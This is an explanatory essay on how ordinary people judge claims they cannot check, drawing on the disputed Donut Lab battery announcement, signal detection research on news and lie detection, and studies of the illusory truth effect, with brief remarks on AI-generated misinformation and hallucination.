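# Can ordinary people judge persuasive claims they cannot check, and what does this mean for AI-generated misinformation?

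## What does it mean to judge a claim one cannot check?

An unverified claim is a statement that the hearer has not checked, whether or not someone else could check it. Most of what anyone knows about medicine, history or how telephones work comes from such claims. Psychologists study how people decide which of them to believe, and how often they decide correctly. Philosophers ask when a layperson, someone without expert knowledge of the subject, may reasonably take another person's word. Both groups must now also consider large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, which can write a fluent and detailed argument for almost any conclusion at almost no cost.

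The problem is older than AI, and a battery announcement illustrates it. In January 2026 the Finnish start-up Donut Lab announced a solid-state battery, which uses a solid in place of the liquid inside an ordinary cell. Lambert (2026) recalls in *Donut Lab hits 409 Wh/kg in battery lab test* that the company called it the first such battery ready for vehicle manufacturing and promised deliveries of a motorcycle powered by it within three months.

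Specialists could not tell from the announcement whether this was true. Kelsey Hatzell of Princeton told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the promised combination of properties "sounds impossible". Paul Braun of the University of Illinois saw no violation of the laws of physics but wanted a lot more data. In March a third specialist said much the same about a recent test, according to the University of Maryland's *Wachsman comments on solid-state battery readiness* (2026). Electrek (2026), a news site for electric vehicles, reported in June that more than 1,300 mostly small investors had put in about $25 million. Presumably few of them knew more about solid electrolytes than the specialists did.

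That same month, a battery researcher working with more than 20 experts concluded that the cell Donut Lab had sent for testing was an ordinary lithium-ion one. The company denies this, and the dispute is unresolved.

### Why a claim goes unchecked

Sometimes the hearer could check and doesn't. Donut Lab had promised a motorcycle on the road by the end of March, and from April anyone with a search engine could look for it. (In September there was still no production vehicle running on the battery.)

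Sometimes the hearer could check a claim, but not before having to decide. The professors were in this position in January, when they knew what to measure but had nothing to measure yet. An investor is in the same position when checking an offer would take a week of reading and the offer closes tonight.

And sometimes the hearer lacks the knowledge to check a claim at all. The experts who examined Donut Lab's cell relied on how much it swelled and on its voltage curve, which shows how its voltage changes as it charges and discharges. Most people would learn nothing from that curve. According to Millar's *Epistemic Obligations of the Laity*, experts know the available evidence and can draw conclusions from it, and laypeople lack both the knowledge and the ability. Publishing the data gives laypeople only the evidence, so they can still only compare the claim with what they already believe.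 Millar points out that this catches a falsehood only if it conflicts with one of those beliefs, so a person with no beliefs about voltage curves can't catch a false claim about them this way.

Whether a claim is uncheckable depends on who is judging it and when. An announcement can include a delivery date that anybody can check alongside details of chemistry that almost nobody can. An electrochemist might be able to check the chemistry but would still be a layperson about mortgages.

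How to help people who believe false news depends on why they believe it. Pfänder and Altay, in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, observe that teaching people to spot false news makes sense if they lack the skill. If they have the skill and believe the false story anyway, the problem may be motivation or inattention, and lessons will do little. Neither teaching the skill nor improving motivation and attention would give a small investor the expertise to check a claim about electrochemistry.

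### The claim and the claimant

Someone who cannot judge a claim may still be able to judge the claimant, meaning the person, organisation or AI system that makes the claim and wants others to believe it. People don't need to know chemistry to understand that a company missed a delivery date, or that Donut Lab's chief executive admitted, as Lambert reports, that the cell under test was not the one customers would get. Lambert concluded that the company had lost its credibility, but in the same article called its newest energy measurement legitimate. Both judgements can be right, because a claimant with a bad record can still make a true statement. Careful claimants can also make mistakes, so evidence about the claimant is always indirect evidence about the claim.

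Evidence about a claimant must also cover both honesty and knowledge, since a person can have one without the other. Millar applies this to people who trust political or religious leaders over scientists on scientific questions. Shared loyalties may be a reason to think that a leader means well, but not that the leader understands the climate. Millar argues that where scientists overwhelmingly agree, laypeople can usually find out what the agreed view is, and should then avoid material that contradicts it. This advice does not help with a new product from a new company, on which no consensus exists.

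### True statements and true conclusions

Claims rarely come alone. They come with supporting statements, and all of these can be true while the conclusion is false.

In September 2026 Donut Lab published two laboratory results. VTT, Finland's national research centre, measured a single cell and found that it stored 409 watt-hours per kilogram. The testing company Intertek then found only 3.4 parts per million of lithium in a sample of the battery. Lithium-ion cells contain lithium in the percent range, and one percent is 10,000 parts per million, so the sample did not come from a lithium-ion cell.

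Lambert (2026), in *Donut Lab really wants us to believe its 'miracle solid-state battery'*, accepts the laboratory work but objects to everything around it. Donut Lab took the cell apart itself. It ordered tests only for lithium and sodium, not for potassium, magnesium, zinc or aluminium, and still would not name the cell's chemistry. To accept the January announcement from the two measurements, a reader must also assume that the sample came from the cell the company says it did, that the company means to sell this cell, and that it can make the cell in quantity. Neither laboratory tested these assumptions, so a reader could confirm every figure in both reports and still not know whether to believe the company.

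People also often give bad arguments for true conclusions. Misleading someone with statements that are each true is called paltering, and both people and AI systems can do it. The dispute over Donut Lab is partly about whether it has done this.

### Discernment and response bias

Signal detection theory gives psychologists a better measure of how well someone judges claims than how often that person is right. The theory grew out of experiments on how well people pick out a signal from noise.

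The theory begins with four outcomes, which *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) defines for true and false information. Judging a true statement true is a hit, and judging it false is a miss. Judging a false statement true is a false alarm, and judging it false is a correct rejection. In the theory, every claim leaves the hearer with an impression of truth, which may be strong or weak. True claims leave stronger impressions on average, but some false claims leave stronger impressions than some true ones. The hearer accepts any claim whose impression is stronger than a certain threshold.

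Discernment is the distance between the two groups: how much more readily a person accepts true statements than false ones. Response bias is the position of the threshold: a general tendency to accept, or to reject, statements whether true or false. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, give the standard formulas. If H is the share of true claims that a person accepts and F the share of false ones, then

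discernment: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes about 0.84 and 40% becomes about −0.25. c is negative for a lenient judge and positive for a strict one.

A person who accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones has a discernment of about 1.1 and a response bias of about −0.3. Another person who accepts 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones has the same discernment, but a response bias of about +0.3. On a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, both score 70%. The score doesn't show that the first person errs mostly by believing false claims and the second mostly by doubting true ones, or how much of the result comes from skill.

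The distinction matters because doubt is easy to mistake for skill. Someone who rejects every claim avoids believing false ones without having to tell them from true ones. In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng describe a study in which American partisans distinguished true political information from false quite well when asked whether it was true. When asked whether they would share it, they were much more selective, but they were as likely to share false items as true ones.

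The threshold can also change with the subject. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate factor called myside bias, in which people accept claims that agree with their views more readily than claims that don't. Discernment also varies with the material, and in the research that Pfänder and Altay review, it is large for news headlines but about zero for lies.

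### The same skill in different surroundings

The base rate, the share of true statements among all those a person meets, matters as much as the characteristics of the judge.

The person in the earlier example, who accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, is twice as likely to accept a claim if it is true as if it is false. This ratio, 80/40 = 2, is called the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the odds that an accepted claim is true equal the odds before anyone judged it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If 90 claims in 100 are true, the starting odds are 9 to 1, and acceptance raises them to 18 to 1, or about 95%. If only 10 in 100 are true, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and acceptance raises them to 2 to 9, or about 18%.

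| True claims in every 100 | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accepted claims that are true | Judgements that are correct | Correct judgements for someone who believes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 72 | 4 | 95% | 78% | 90% |
| 50 | 40 | 20 | 67% | 70% | 50% |
| 10 | 8 | 36 | 18% | 62% | 10% |

The person in the table is equally skilled in every row, but ends up with nearly all true beliefs when most claimants are honest and mostly false beliefs when most claims are false. For even half of the accepted claims to be true in the second case, the likelihood ratio would have to reach 9, which means the person would have to keep accepting 80% of the true claims while accepting fewer than 9% of the false ones.

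In the top row, someone who believes everything is correct 90% of the time, compared with 78% for the discerning person. The discerning person rejects 24 claims, 18 of which are true. When most claims are true, being suspicious means rejecting many true ones, which may be why people are not very suspicious. Hubeny and colleagues note that people generally have a low threshold for accepting statements, and attribute this to most of the information people meet being true.

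News looks like the top row, at least in some countries. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, estimate that misinformation makes up about 5% of the online news people read in the United States and Europe. Drawing on earlier experiments, they assume that people accept about 60% of true news and 30% of false news, again a likelihood ratio of 2. Together, these figures imply that about 97% of the news people accept is true, though I would not rely heavily on that number.

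The estimate counts whole outlets as reliable or unreliable and leaves out personal posts, group chats and memes. Its authors warn that it may not hold in the global south.

People's habits also change somewhat with their environment, which the table doesn't account for. In the experiments in *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, participants read news feeds with mostly true or mostly false headlines. They made more errors, and faster ones, on whichever type was rarer. Their first intuitions had adjusted to the mix, as Bayesian reasoning would recommend, but the adjustment persisted somewhat. A person who moves from a truthful environment to an untruthful one can therefore keep a threshold that suited the old one.

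It is often unclear which base rate applies. A Donut Lab investor could have seen the announcement as a statement by a company with a well-known backer, or as one more battery breakthrough. Lambert was wary of breakthroughs that never leave the laboratory, and covered this one only because the company presented it as a product about to ship in a real vehicle. Each description suggests different starting odds, and being good at reading technical prose doesn't help a reader choose between them.

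### What AI adds to the question

Developers make a large language model (LLM) by training a large neural network on text until it predicts well which words come next, and then training it further to converse and follow instructions. Though much of what an LLM writes is true, AI-generated misinformation is false or misleading content that an AI system produces, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Examples include false news stories that a propagandist orders from a chatbot and a chatbot's answer that tells a parent the wrong dose of a medicine.

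Researchers call the latter kind of error a hallucination, but they use the word loosely. *HAD* (2025) applies it to output that seems credible but is factually wrong or unfaithful to the material the system was given. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves it for confidently incorrect answers, as distinct from answers in which the system expresses uncertainty. Only 35% of recent papers on hallucination share this definition. The distinction is useful to laypeople because an expression of doubt is a warning they can act on without knowing anything about the subject.

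*HACK* (2025) cites an earlier distinction that bears on whether a machine can lie. An answer is dishonest if it departs from the model's own internal "beliefs", and untrue if it is wrong, whatever those beliefs may be. A reader who sees only the answer cannot tell whether it is dishonest or merely untrue.

Human intent still affects readers' likelihood ratio. Someone who wants to deceive can have an LLM write twenty versions of a false claim and publish the one that the most readers accept. This raises the share of false claims that readers accept and pushes the ratio down towards 1, the point at which accepting a claim carries no information about whether it is true.

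## How well do people tell true statements from false ones?

Psychologists have found in hundreds of experiments that people can tell true news headlines from false ones fairly well, but can barely tell whether a stranger is lying. These findings can both be right because a headline gives people more evidence to judge by than a stranger's face does.

### News headlines

Pfänder and Altay pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of real headlines, some true and others that fact-checkers had found false. The average participant rated about 20 headlines, often formatted as Facebook posts. The articles gave 303 estimates of discernment, meaning how much more accurate people rated true headlines than false ones, and 298 were above zero.

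The pooled estimate was d = 1.12. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. Researchers use it to put results on a common scale when, for example, one study asks for a yes or no and another for a rating from 1 to 7. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1.12 means that a true headline picked at random scores higher than a false one about 79 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing.

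The raw ratings look less impressive. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), true headlines averaged 0.60 and false ones 0.36, so both averages were on the correct side of the midpoint but not far from it.

A perfect judge would have rated every true headline 1 and every false one 0. Participants' ratings were off by 0.40 for true headlines and 0.36 for false ones, so they doubted true news slightly more than they believed false news. Across all the studies, this tendency towards doubt was small (d = 0.32), and about a third of the estimates don't show it.

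Much of the doubt was political. Participants in these experiments told true headlines from false ones about equally well whether or not the headlines suited their party. But they tended to doubt unwelcome headlines, true and false alike, while showing no clear bias toward belief or doubt on welcome ones.

Many people can do badly even when the average is good. Pfänder and Altay had individual ratings from about 42,000 participants, 80% of whom rated true headlines above false ones. Another 12% rated false headlines above true ones, though some of them must have done so by chance, since each participant rated so few headlines.

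In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the raw data from 31 American experiments with 11,561 participants, converting every answer to "true" or "false". Participants were right 68% of the time, and about equally often on true and false headlines, so they showed no overall bias towards doubt. The form of the question may explain part of the disagreement. Pfänder and Altay found much less scepticism in studies with yes-or-no answers than in studies with a four-point scale. Some of the scepticism is therefore only mild disbelief, with people rating a true headline "somewhat accurate" instead of "very accurate".

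### Lies

In a typical lie-detection experiment, volunteers tell the truth or lie for about a minute, and strangers judge which they are doing. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) covers 206 reports of such experiments, with 24,483 judges. The judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of the truths and just under 48% of the lies.

The table sets this beside the American headline data, using the formulas for discernment and the likelihood ratio from the previous section.

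| | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | Correct overall | Discernment (d′) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines (Sultan and colleagues) | 69% | 33% | 68% | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Strangers' statements (Bond and DePaulo) | 61% | 52% | 54% | 0.2 | 1.2 |

A likelihood ratio of 1.2 means a typical judge is only 1.2 times as likely to believe a true statement as a lie, so the judge's belief is close to useless as evidence. If half of a stranger's statements are lies, a typical judge who believes one of them is right about 54% of the time.

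Bond and DePaulo resist the conclusion that people can't detect lies. They estimate the ability at d = 0.40, which is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. But their d compares the gap between how people judge truths and lies with the differences between judges. Judges differ very little from one another, so even a small gap gives a fairly large d. The percentages are more useful for deciding whether to believe a stranger.

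Watching the speaker doesn't help much, and the little skill judges showed came mostly from the words. Judges who saw video without sound were right 50.5% of the time, those who heard only the sound 53%, and those who had both 54%. In experiments that compared the formats directly, people who read a transcript did about as well as people who heard the speaker, and better than people who watched silent video.

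A speaker's manner can also mislead. Bond and DePaulo think that people picture liars as tormented people who fidget and avoid eye contact, and then look for those signs. Honest people who badly want to be believed can look tormented too. In silent video, judges believed 54% of speakers who had no special reason to convince anyone and 47% of those who did. *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (Levine, 2022) gives the example of an honest autistic person whose manner strikes others as deceptive.

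Researchers disagree about why people fail to detect lies. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), by Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond, considers two explanations: people may rely on the wrong signs, or liars may give off too few signs for anyone to use. Training could correct the first problem but not the second. Hartwig and Bond also found that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59), so a liar who seems competent is presumably more likely to be believed.

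### Belief as the default

The judges in these experiments believed more than half of what they heard, even though they knew their task was to catch liars. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, built a theory on this tendency. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, he argues that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and that they usually don't consider the possibility of deception. In his first experiment, as a graduate student, he and a colleague made participants suspicious, but the participants still leaned towards belief.

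Levine at first blamed lazy thinking for people's tendency to believe what they are told. He now considers the tendency sensible, since most people are honest most of the time and conversation would hardly work if listeners questioned every sentence. The drawback is that listeners occasionally believe a lie.

*Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, a commentary by Levine, claims that people's accuracy at catching lies as they hear them approaches zero when nothing prompts them to consider lying. Experimenters provide that prompt by asking participants about lying, so if Levine is right, the 48% figure overstates how well people do without it.

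Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, favour a different explanation, the psychologist Chris Street's adaptive lie detector theory. On this account, people weigh the evidence when there is some. Otherwise they make an educated guess that the speaker is telling the truth, because most communication is honest. The two theories differ when good evidence of a lie is available but nobody has asked whether the speaker is lying. Street's theory predicts that listeners would use that evidence, whereas on Levine's they might never look for it. Both theories predict that people will believe a claim they have no way to assess.

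Making people more distrustful may not help them tell truths from lies. Stel and van Dijk report that participants in a setting that encouraged distrust judged both truths and lies less accurately than participants in one that encouraged trust. Levine replies that suspicion helps only where lies are common or harmful.

### What people have to go on

Headlines are easier to judge because readers know something about the world they describe, such as what a president can do and what hospitals are like. False news also tends to differ from true news in ways a reader can notice. Pfänder and Altay cite research finding that it is more sensational, surprising and politically slanted. When a stranger describes an ordinary weekend, the listener has no such clues, because a true account and an invented one would both fit what the listener knows.

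Levine advises ignoring a speaker's manner and thinking hard about the content, but he adds that judging whether content is plausible takes background knowledge. His example is a report that people in an experiment detected lies with 36% accuracy. Anyone can see that this is low, but a specialist would also know that it is unusual, because studies average 54% and mostly fall within six points of that. The report might still be true, but the specialist would want to know how the result came about, while most other readers would pass over it.

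A layperson judging the technical core of an unfamiliar claim is in roughly the same position as someone judging whether a stranger's account of a weekend is true, because nothing they know conflicts with the statement. Discernment on that part of the claim should therefore be closer to 0.2 than to 0.9.

Most technical claims also come with material that anyone can judge, such as a delivery date, and in judging it a layperson is more like a news reader. Knowing the type of story can help even someone who doesn't understand the details. Marianne Junger and colleagues surveyed people who had nearly fallen for a fraud. According to the summary of the results in *Contextualizing interviews to detect verbal cues to truths and deceit*, knowledge about fraud had saved them about half of the time. That knowledge is about how frauds work, so it carries over from one product to the next.

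Pfänder and Altay found no clear difference in discernment between headlines about COVID-19 and headlines on a mix of other subjects, including science, health and economics. This is weak evidence against placing technical claims so close to lies, because a headline about science is usually not a technical claim in the sense that matters here. A reader can reject a miracle cure for cancer on general knowledge, without being able to assess any of the chemistry. So even if expertise matters a great deal for technical claims, people would not necessarily do worse on these headlines.

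### Who does better

Sultan and colleagues looked for the characteristics of people who judge headlines well. Using a statistical model that accounts for differences between individual participants and headlines, they estimated average discernment at 1.19, somewhat above the figure in the table. They then estimated how much each characteristic raises or lowers discernment.

Analytical thinking, measured with the cognitive reflection test, mattered most. Each question on the test has an obvious answer that is wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? The obvious answer is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. People who scored well above average on the test had a discernment 0.66 higher than people who scored well below it, equivalent to roughly ten percentage points of accuracy. They were also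 somewhat more inclined to call a headline false.

Sultan and colleagues say that researchers don't know why the test predicts good judgement. High scorers may take more time, distrust their first impression, or remember more about which sources are reliable. If they do better because they remember more, teaching people to slow down would do little to help them on a subject they know nothing about.

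Education had no detectable effect on discernment (estimate 0.07, uncertainty range 0.00 to 0.13). More educated participants were slightly more inclined to believe headlines, whether true or false. Sultan and colleagues call this striking because schools and universities so often promise to teach critical thinking.

The estimate for education compares people of the same age and party who have the same score for analytical thinking. If schooling makes people more analytical, that benefit appears in the estimate for analytical thinking instead. The result therefore shows that a degree adds little to judgement among otherwise similar people, but schooling could still improve judgement by making people more analytical.

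Older participants did better than younger ones and were more sceptical, although other studies find that older people share more false news. Older people who sign up for online experiments are probably more used to the internet than most people their age. Men and women did equally well. Democrats did better than Republicans by 0.42. Sultan and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that false news in the United States more often favours conservative positions and true news more often favours liberal ones. A Republican and a Democrat who were equally inclined to believe news that favours their own party would then get different scores.

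Both groups were more likely to accept headlines that suited them. This tendency was stronger among analytical thinkers, perhaps because they are better at finding reasons for what they want to believe. Sultan and colleagues advise caution because the difference is small and some large studies have failed to find it.

Estimates of how well people judge news depend heavily on where researchers recruit them. People recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, outscored people from the survey company Lucid by 0.60, nearly as much as the gap between strong and weak analytical thinkers. This may be because some Mechanical Turk workers take many such studies, or because some people on any platform click through without reading.

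All these participants were American. *Digital health misinformation in Southeast Asia*, a review of studies on health claims, found no demographic group that was consistently more susceptible. Education and analytical thinking were associated with people's judgements, but the associations varied by claim and country.

Sultan and colleagues did not test whether knowledge of the subject affects how well people tell true statements from false ones. If Levine is right, this knowledge should matter more than any of the characteristics they did test when a claim is technical.

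### Would people do as well outside the experiment?

Pfänder and Altay largely agree with the optimistic reading of the headline studies, which is that most people can already spot false news. They also take the results as support for having crowds of ordinary people check facts. However, they discuss several features of the experiments that could make people look better at spotting false news than they are.

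The choice of headlines is the most serious of these. Nearly all the studies took their false items from fact-checking websites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, while the true items mostly came from mainstream news outlets. A story reaches a fact-checking site because somebody found it suspicious and somebody else could show that it was false, so the sample leaves out falsehoods that nobody noticed. Participants may also have seen the debunking before they took part, and Pfänder and Altay concede that fact-checkers' past work could account for some of the discernment they measured.

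Three papers avoided the problem by using software to collect headlines as news outlets published them. Participants rated the headlines soon afterwards, before anyone could have looked up the answer. The 10,170 participants, all in the United States, showed less discernment than the average in the meta-analysis and leaned towards believing false news rather than doubting true news. Pfänder and Altay accept that the general lean towards doubt probably depends on how researchers select false news.

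Three papers from one country can't outweigh 67 papers from forty countries, but their conditions are closer to those of a person reading this morning's news, when nobody has yet debunked the false stories. They are also the better guide to how people judge new technical claims, which nobody has debunked yet either.

Experimenters also ask participants to judge accuracy, which people scrolling through a feed may not do. Pfänder and Altay agree that being asked may make participants more attentive. The American partisans in the previous section could tell true from false but shared both about equally, which is a reason to take this concern seriously. Pfänder and Altay reply that people outside the laboratory may protect themselves by relying on sources with a good reputation and avoiding those with a bad one. This would explain why most people see little false news, but it helps less when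 a source has no reputation yet.

About half the headlines in a typical experiment are false, far more than in most people's reading, and Sultan and colleagues list this among their limitations. It probably affects people's threshold for calling a headline false more than their skill at telling true from false. People adjust to the mix they see, so seeing so many false headlines could make them more sceptical than they are at home. Lie-detection research has the same weakness. In 343 of Bond and DePaulo's 384 groups of judges, exactly half of the statements were lies.

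Because false news is a small share of the news people see in ordinary life, Pfänder and Altay conclude that wrongly rejecting true stories may do more damage to what people know than wrongly accepting false ones. This is a good argument wherever most news is true.

### Gullible or vigilant?

These numbers bear on an older dispute about whether people can understand a statement without believing it. Descartes thought people first understand a statement and then decide whether to believe it. Spinoza thought people believe a statement in the act of understanding it, and that rejecting it takes a further step.

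In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues tested whether distraction makes people believe information they have been told is false. Participants read about a criminal defendant, including some information marked as false, and then proposed a prison sentence. Those who had to do a distracting task while they read were more likely to believe the false information, and it affected the sentences they proposed. Time pressure had the same effect in another experiment, in which participants read about a college student. Gilbert and his colleagues concluded that, as Spinoza argued, people believe what they read before they can reject it, and if something interrupts them, they don't go on to reject what is false.

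In an earlier experiment, Gilbert's team had participants learn the meanings of invented "Hopi" words and told them after each sentence whether it was true. Participants who were interrupted later remembered false sentences as true more often than true sentences as false. In *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) repeated the experiment with statements about the real world, some plausible and some not. They got the same result for plausible statements, but for implausible ones, participants remembered true statements as false more often than false statements as true.

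This is hard to reconcile with the view that people automatically believe everything they take in. They seem instead to guess from background knowledge when memory fails, which is close to Street's view of lie detection. Defenders of Spinoza's view have other evidence. *Belief*, a recent philosophical paper, points out that people under mental load use the information they have taken in as a premise for further conclusions, as they would a belief. But even if Vorms and colleagues are right, guessing from background knowledge does not protect hearers who have no sense of what is plausible.

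*Epistemic Vigilance*, by Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues, takes the opposite side, arguing that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. Its reasoning is evolutionary. People depend on one another for information, which exposes them to mistakes and deceit. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them freely, and listening would stop being worthwhile. Since people still listen to one another, they must have some defence.

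The headline studies fit this view reasonably well, at least where participants judged familiar kinds of news and had time to think. The lie-detection studies fit it badly if vigilance means reading a speaker's face, but better if it means comparing claims with what one knows and remembering who was wrong before, because the experiments give participants almost no chance to do either. Gilbert's experiments interrupt people during the process that Sperber and his colleagues describe, so a person could accept a statement for a moment and still question it a few seconds later.

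Researchers disagree about why most speakers are honest. Levine treats widespread honesty as the reason trust works. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, a reply to the philosopher Kourken Michaelian, Sperber (2013) argues that this honesty results largely from listeners' vigilance. If Sperber is right, people can't expect the same honesty from speakers whom no listener can catch lying, such as an expert addressing laypeople on a technical question when no other experts are listening.

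## Why do familiar, fluent and plausible statements seem true?

Signal detection theory does not explain where a hearer's impression of truth comes from. Some of it comes from the content of the claim, and some from having met the words before or from how easy they are to take in. Whoever makes the claim can make the words more familiar and easier to take in without making the claim any truer.

### The repetition experiment

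Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, had students rate how certain they were that each of 60 statements about politics, sport, the arts and other subjects was true or false. One statement, quoted by Bernstein (2005), was that the thigh bone is the longest bone in the human body. It sounds reasonable, but few students would have known it for certain. The students rated two more lists at two-week intervals, each mixing statements from the earlier sessions with new ones. Ratings of the repeated statements went up, whether the statements were true or false, while ratings of the others did not change. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, the tendency to rate a statement as truer after encountering it before.

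Many later studies took place in a single session. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, first showed participants 16 claims about climate and weather, each for eight seconds. Participants then spent 15 minutes on other tasks, such as answering questions about a passage on bread. Finally, they rated 32 claims, half of which they had already seen, on a six-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The researchers varied which claims were repeated, so that a claim one person had seen before was new to another. Any difference in average ratings between repeated and new claims must therefore come from the earlier reading, not the claims themselves.

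Repeating a statement makes it seem modestly more true. Lesche and Stump (2026), in *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, combined the raw data from 12,249 participants in 59 studies. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), repetition raised a statement's rating by 0.08. In studies that asked only for "true" or "false", it multiplied the odds of a "true" answer by 1.87. Their figures imply that a typical participant calls a typical statement true about 51% of the time when it is new and 66% of the time when it is repeated.

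The effect of repetition varies a lot between people and much less between statements. If the individual effects follow a bell curve, Lesche and Stump's estimates imply that for about one person in five, repetition either has no effect or makes statements seem less true. Researchers have had little success in identifying these people, and neither cognitive ability nor thinking style reliably predicts how strongly repetition affects someone.

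### How strong the evidence is

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Their corrected estimate is g = 0.37, with an uncertainty range of 0.30 to 0.44. (Hedges' g is Cohen's d adjusted for small samples.) An effect of this size means that a randomly chosen repeated statement is rated higher than a new one about 60 times in 100. In the comparable figure for headlines, true ones were rated higher than false ones 79 times in 100.

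The correction was necessary because some studies that found no significant effect seem never to have been published. An earlier review had found that 96% of studies of the effect reported a statistically significant result. Ye and colleagues plotted each estimate against its precision. If researchers published everything, the estimates from small studies would scatter evenly around the average. Instead, most of the small studies had significant positive results, and few fell just short of significance.

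Ye and colleagues then applied a method called PEESE, which works out how the measured effect grows as studies become less precise and uses this to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. This lowered the average to 0.37. The most precise studies already clustered around that value, which is some reason to trust it. However, the method is less reliable when studies differ widely, as these do. Many studies also left out statistics needed for the calculation, and different assumptions about the missing numbers gave averages between 0.35 and 0.44. The exact size is therefore uncertain, but selective publishing is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

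Much depends on what happens when people first meet a statement:

| Condition | Effect (g) | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| **Task at first exposure** | | |
| Judging whether the statement is true | 0.10 | 78 |
| Another task, such as rating how interesting it is | 0.42 | 213 |
| Only reading or listening | 0.47 | 73 |
| **Cue about truth at first exposure** | | |
| Cue that the statement is false | −0.18 | 40 |
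| No cue | 0.43 | 287 |
| Cue that the statement is true | 0.70 | 33 |
| **Length of first exposure** | | |
| At the participant's own pace | 0.34 | 179 |
| 5 seconds or less | 0.39 | 77 |
| More than 5 seconds | 0.48 | 92 |
| **Type of item** | | |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| Ordinary statements, such as trivia | 0.41 | 309 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 12 |

The negative number means that participants rated a repeated statement as less true than a new one if something had marked it as false the first time. Marking worked well when people read a statement and were then told it was false. Simple labels had no reliable effect, though only five estimates bear on labels. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference.

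The result for length of exposure is the least certain because it weakened under some assumptions about missing data. Headlines may show a smaller effect than trivia because readers are more wary of anything that looks like a social media post. They may also do so because researchers choose trivia statements to be ambiguous, but often don't choose headlines that way.

The effect also lasts. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested 567 people immediately and after a day, a week and a month. The effect shrank over time but was still present after a month.

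### Two explanations

The older explanation is processing fluency, the ease people feel when they read, hear or understand a statement. Reading a sentence once makes it easier to read again. People notice the ease but not its cause, and take it as a sign that the sentence is true. If this is right, other ways of making a sentence easier to process should also make it seem truer, and some do. For example, people rate statements as truer when they are printed in colours that stand out from the background. But in a doctoral thesis, Henderson tried twice to confirm an earlier finding that concrete wording makes statements seem truer, and found no effect large enough to matter.

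Unkelbach and Rom (2017), in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, propose that repeated statements seem truer because of the links they leave in memory. They treat memory as a network of connected ideas. Someone who reads that the thigh bone is the longest bone links "thigh bone" with "longest". When the statement comes up again, its parts already fit together in that person's memory, and people judge truth by this fit. The repeated statement also feels easy to process, but in this theory the ease is a by-product.

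The two explanations make the same prediction about a sentence repeated word for word, but different predictions about a sentence that contradicts it. Suppose the same reader later sees the statement that the thigh bone is shorter than the shin bone. Most of the words are familiar, so the sentence should be easy to read, and the fluency account therefore predicts that it will seem truer than a new statement. The referential account predicts that it will seem less true, because it conflicts with the link already in memory.

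*Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) describes a test by Unkelbach and Rom in which participants responded faster to contradictions of statements they had seen than to entirely new statements, yet rated the contradictions as less true. Ease of processing alone can't explain that result.

Mikell and Powell pointed out, however, that nobody had warned these participants that the first statements might be false, so they may simply have learned them as facts. In their own three experiments, they warned participants and used contradictions that take some reasoning to spot. For example, one false statement was that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986. People who had seen it were later less inclined to accept the true statement that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. To notice the conflict, a reader has to work out that Columbia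 had a crew and that they died.

The effects were small, and one of the secondary analyses in the third experiment was consistent with no effect. Mikell and Powell conclude that reading a statement makes people believe it a little, even when they know it may be false, much as Gilbert and his colleagues argued. They still think fluency accounts for part of the ordinary repetition effect.

People can also learn to treat ease of reading as a sign of falsehood. Unkelbach and Stahl, in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, found that people read a repeated statement more easily whether they want to or not, but can change how they interpret that ease. When the researchers told participants that every statement in the first phase had been false, participants changed their interpretation accordingly.

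Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) found that this reversal is harder to teach with repetition than with colour contrast. Participants who had learned to distrust statements in high-contrast colours did not then distrust repeated ones. If repetition worked only through a general feeling of ease, their distrust should have carried over. Repetition probably does something more, perhaps strengthening links in memory, as Unkelbach and Rom propose.

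### Plausibility and prior knowledge

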